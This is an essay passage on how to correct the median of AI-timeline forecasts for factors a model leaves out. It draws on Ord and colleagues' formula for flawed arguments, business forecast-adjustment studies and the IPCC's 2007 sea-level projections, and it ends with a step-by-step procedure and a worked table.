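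Technology forecasts nearly always extrapolate beyond their data, so a vague allowance for "model error" will do little to correct the median. A forecaster who can estimate the direction of the error and roughly how it grows can correct the median better. Suppose a model predicts growth of one order of magnitude a year, and the forecaster expects real progress to fall behind by 0.02 × t² orders of magnitude after t years. A milestone three orders away then arrives 0.2 years later than the model predicts, one six orders away arrives a year later, and one ten orders away arrives almost four years later. Multiplying every predicted wait by a fixed factor can't produce this pattern, because it delays near and distant milestones by the same proportion.

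### Mixing in a fallback forecast

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for the possibility that an argument is simply wrong. They were interested in safety studies that put the chance of a catastrophe, such as one caused by a particle accelerator, at one in a billion or less. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the study's argument is sound, then

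P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

The study gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the study's figure of one in a billion.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and retraction catches only the worst errors. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation, and AI timelines have had at least the last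 two. The AI Futures Project's first model left out diminishing returns, a modelling error, and contained a bug, a calculation error.

The formula matters most when a model gives an extreme probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. If there were a 10% chance that their method was unsound, and in that case a 20% chance of arrival by 2043, the overall probability would be 2.4%, six times as high. Their confidence in each of their ten steps would hardly affect this figure, because most of it comes from the possibility that the method was unsound.

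Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Their correction raises the probability only because they chose cases where it starts near zero. The same correction would lower a probability that starts near 100%.

The model gives a 50% chance of arrival by its median date, so whether the median moves earlier or later depends only on the fallback. It moves later if the fallback gives less than a 50% chance by that date, and earlier if it gives more. In the example with a five-year median, 20% weight on a fallback moves the median to at most 6.1 years, even if the technology never arrives in the fallback. With 40% weight on the 20-year fallback, the median is 7.2 years.

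The fallback needs to come from outside the model, and one candidate is a mixture of other people's forecasts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians ranged from 4 to 40 years, would be a reasonable choice. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

Ord and colleagues also point out that adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. The AI Futures Project's three estimation methods aren't independent, because they share one simulation.

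### How well people adjust forecasts by judgement

All of these methods use numbers that somebody has to estimate by judgement, so it matters whether such judgements improve forecasts. The best evidence comes from businesses. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 product demand forecasts at four companies. Software made the first forecast, and staff then adjusted it for things the software didn't account for, such as a coming promotion.

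The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy, probably because staff made large changes when they had real information and small ones because they wanted to contribute. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, and staff more often moved a forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it. This suggests a bias towards optimism, since people in a company generally hope that sales will be high.

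Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch found in 1990 that a plain average of a statistical model's forecast and a manager's forecast did better than either alone. This is consistent with mixing the two, and it suggests that judgement should not replace the model entirely.

AI forecasters' adjustments are probably less reliable than the supply-chain adjustments Fildes and colleagues studied, because AI forecasters get almost no feedback on arrival dates, while supply-chain staff get feedback every month on thousands of products. If the business results carry over, an adjustment of a month or two isn't worth making, and forecasters should be most suspicious of adjustments towards the date they hope for. That date may be early for the founder of an AI company and late for a researcher who worries about seeming foolish.

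### Sea level without the ice

A forecaster can leave a factor out and say so, which may seem more honest than guessing its size. The IPCC did this in 2007 when it projected sea level rise by the end of the century.

Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up, and some scientists feared that ice sheets could slide into the sea much faster than before. Models couldn't represent this. The IPCC decided that the published research gave no basis for estimating the effect, so it assumed that the ice would keep flowing as fast as it had in 1993–2003. Its headline range for sea-level rise was 18–59 centimetres across all emission scenarios.

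The IPCC stated in the table's heading that the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. It added in the text that the upper ends of the sea-level projections would be 10–20 centimetres higher if the extra ice flow grew in proportion to warming, and that it could not rule out larger values or give an upper bound.

Many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper bound anyway. The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9–88 centimetres, and press accounts concluded that the IPCC had lowered its forecast, although the middle of the range for each scenario had hardly changed. The newer range was for a date a few years earlier, and the IPCC had treated the uncertainties differently. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* later that year that the IPCC's emphasis on agreed numbers leads policymakers to focus on those numbers and give less attention to what they leave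 out.

The IPCC began including rapid ice flow in its 2013 report, which gave a likely sea-level rise of 52–98 centimetres by 2100 under the highest emissions. It warned that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. A special report in 2019 raised the range to 61–110 centimetres. In 2021 the IPCC gave 63–101 centimetres and said, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. It showed that possibility as a separate dashed line on the main chart. The reports' slightly different starting dates account for only a few centimetres of the difference.

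In its 2007 sea-level projections, the IPCC assumed zero change in ice flow because it couldn't defend any other number, although it knew that a change was more likely to raise sea level than lower it. This turned out to be a poor assumption. In 2021, the IPCC instead gave the range it could support and showed, on the same chart, the outcome it couldn't rule out.

### Matching the correction to the omission

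AI timeline models have omissions of several kinds, and each calls for a different correction:

- A government ban or a war over chip factories either happens or doesn't, so it suits mixing. A forecaster can give it a probability and use the formula for a stall.
- A shortage of training data would gradually pull progress below the model's line. A growing discrepancy term fits it best, because it would delay superintelligence more than an Automated Coder. The gap that Naam reports between benchmark results and real work is a similar case.
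- AI systems that design better chips would bring later milestones forward and hardly affect the first one, so here too a single multiplier is wrong.
- Unknown mistakes in the model have no obvious direction, and widening is the natural response.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have used versions of all of these. The most questionable is the correction for unknown mistakes, for which Lifland and Halstead moved their medians later. That would be right if unknown mistakes usually made such models' dates too early, as the first four mistakes corrected in the *AI 2027* model did. The surprises of 2026 went the other way, and the group began moving its dates earlier that spring. A few surprises in one group's models are not enough to set a multiplier, especially since the group found the first four together.

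In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides, which was easier to defend on the evidence he had. But widening also has a drawback, because it adds probability to the next year or two, and some people who rely on the forecast may act on that.

### Which median should come first

The case for leading with the corrected median is that readers take the headline as the author's belief. The IPCC's readers did this despite a warning in the table itself, and *AI 2027*'s readers took its title as the median. If a model gives 2030 and its author expects 2032, someone who plans around a headline of 2030 is using a date its author doesn't expect. The uncorrected median also isn't neutral, because it assumes every omitted factor has no effect.

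The most practical objection is double counting. A trend may already include the omitted factor. The forecaster may also have chosen the model's inputs partly to produce a plausible answer, so a correction at the end would be the second one. Readers who believe that forecasters are always too early will add a delay of their own. Cantarelli and colleagues cite critics of the British uplifts who complain of a "contingency on a contingency", meaning an allowance on top of a budget that already has one. HM Treasury can avoid this by reducing the uplift for each risk that planners have dealt with, but a correction based on a hunch can't be reduced risk by risk.

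Motivated adjustment is harder to detect. Cotra assumed a lower rate of algorithmic progress than the published one, and although she did so in good faith, all her reasons favored a lower rate. A forecaster who adjusts only the final date has even more freedom, because the adjustment doesn't have to fit any data.

The objection I'd give most weight is the loss of transparency.

Crox and Alexander could trace Cotra's error to the growth rate because she had written it down. If she had published only a final date, adjusted by feel, nobody could have found out which part was wrong. Other people can also vary one input to a model and see how its median changes, which they can't do with a personal judgement.

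An author can answer most of these objections by publishing both the corrected median and the model median. The corrected median should come first because it is the one the author believes, with the model median in the same sentence and the reasons for the difference directly below. If the author can't break an adjustment down into factors, it should widen the range and leave the median unchanged, unless a past record shows which way such errors go.

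Ord would avoid single dates altogether. He notes that Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts has a median of 2030 but an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. He thinks saying "no idea when it will happen" would mislead people less than saying "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. This is good advice for anyone making plans, but it won't stop readers from picking out one number. When the IPCC published a range in 2007, readers seized on its upper end.

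### A procedure

1. Run the model and record its median before making any adjustment, so that the inputs can't drift towards the desired answer.
2. List the omitted factors, with as much effort spent on those that would speed progress up as on those that would slow it down. Then ask someone who expects a different date to add to the list. The National Research Council recommends outside audits for this reason, because forecasters can't notice their own blind spots.
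3. Cross out any factor that was already acting, at the same strength, during the years the trend covers.
4. Give each remaining factor a direction, a size and a probability, and say when its effect would start.
5. Combine them, publish both medians with the list, and reduce any general allowance for factors that are now on it.
6. Score both medians later by the same rule.

Here is how steps 3 to 5 might look for the model with a five-year median and a spread of 0.6.

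| Omitted factor | Direction | Effect on the wait | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of training data | Later | 30% longer | 50% |
| AI helps to design chips | Earlier | 10% shorter | 40% |
| Long government ban | Later | No arrival for decades | 10% |
| Growing research budgets | None | Already in the trend | |

If the factors are independent, the first two raise the median from 5 years to 5.5, and the ban raises it to 6. The forecaster would publish "six years, or five according to the model alone". A reader who thinks a ban is impossible can use 5.5 instead, and one who disagrees with the 30% can replace it and recalculate.

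The forecasts can't be scored until the technology arrives, which may take years. In the meantime, the forecaster can check the factors (whether data ran short, for example) and compare the actual pace with the pace each median implies. When the technology arrives, the forecaster divides the actual wait by each predicted wait. An arrival after seven years gives 1.4 for the model and about 1.2 for the corrected forecast. Forecasts whose dates have passed without an arrival have to stay in the record, or it will omit the late cases.

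Comparing one corrected forecast with the original proves little. If the corrected and uncorrected medians were equally likely to be closer to the outcome, the corrected one would be closer in at least 15 of 20 independent forecasts only about 2% of the time. A set of 20 forecasts would also give the forecaster a reference class, so the next correction could start from the typical ratio between the model's forecasts and the outcomes instead of from a guess.
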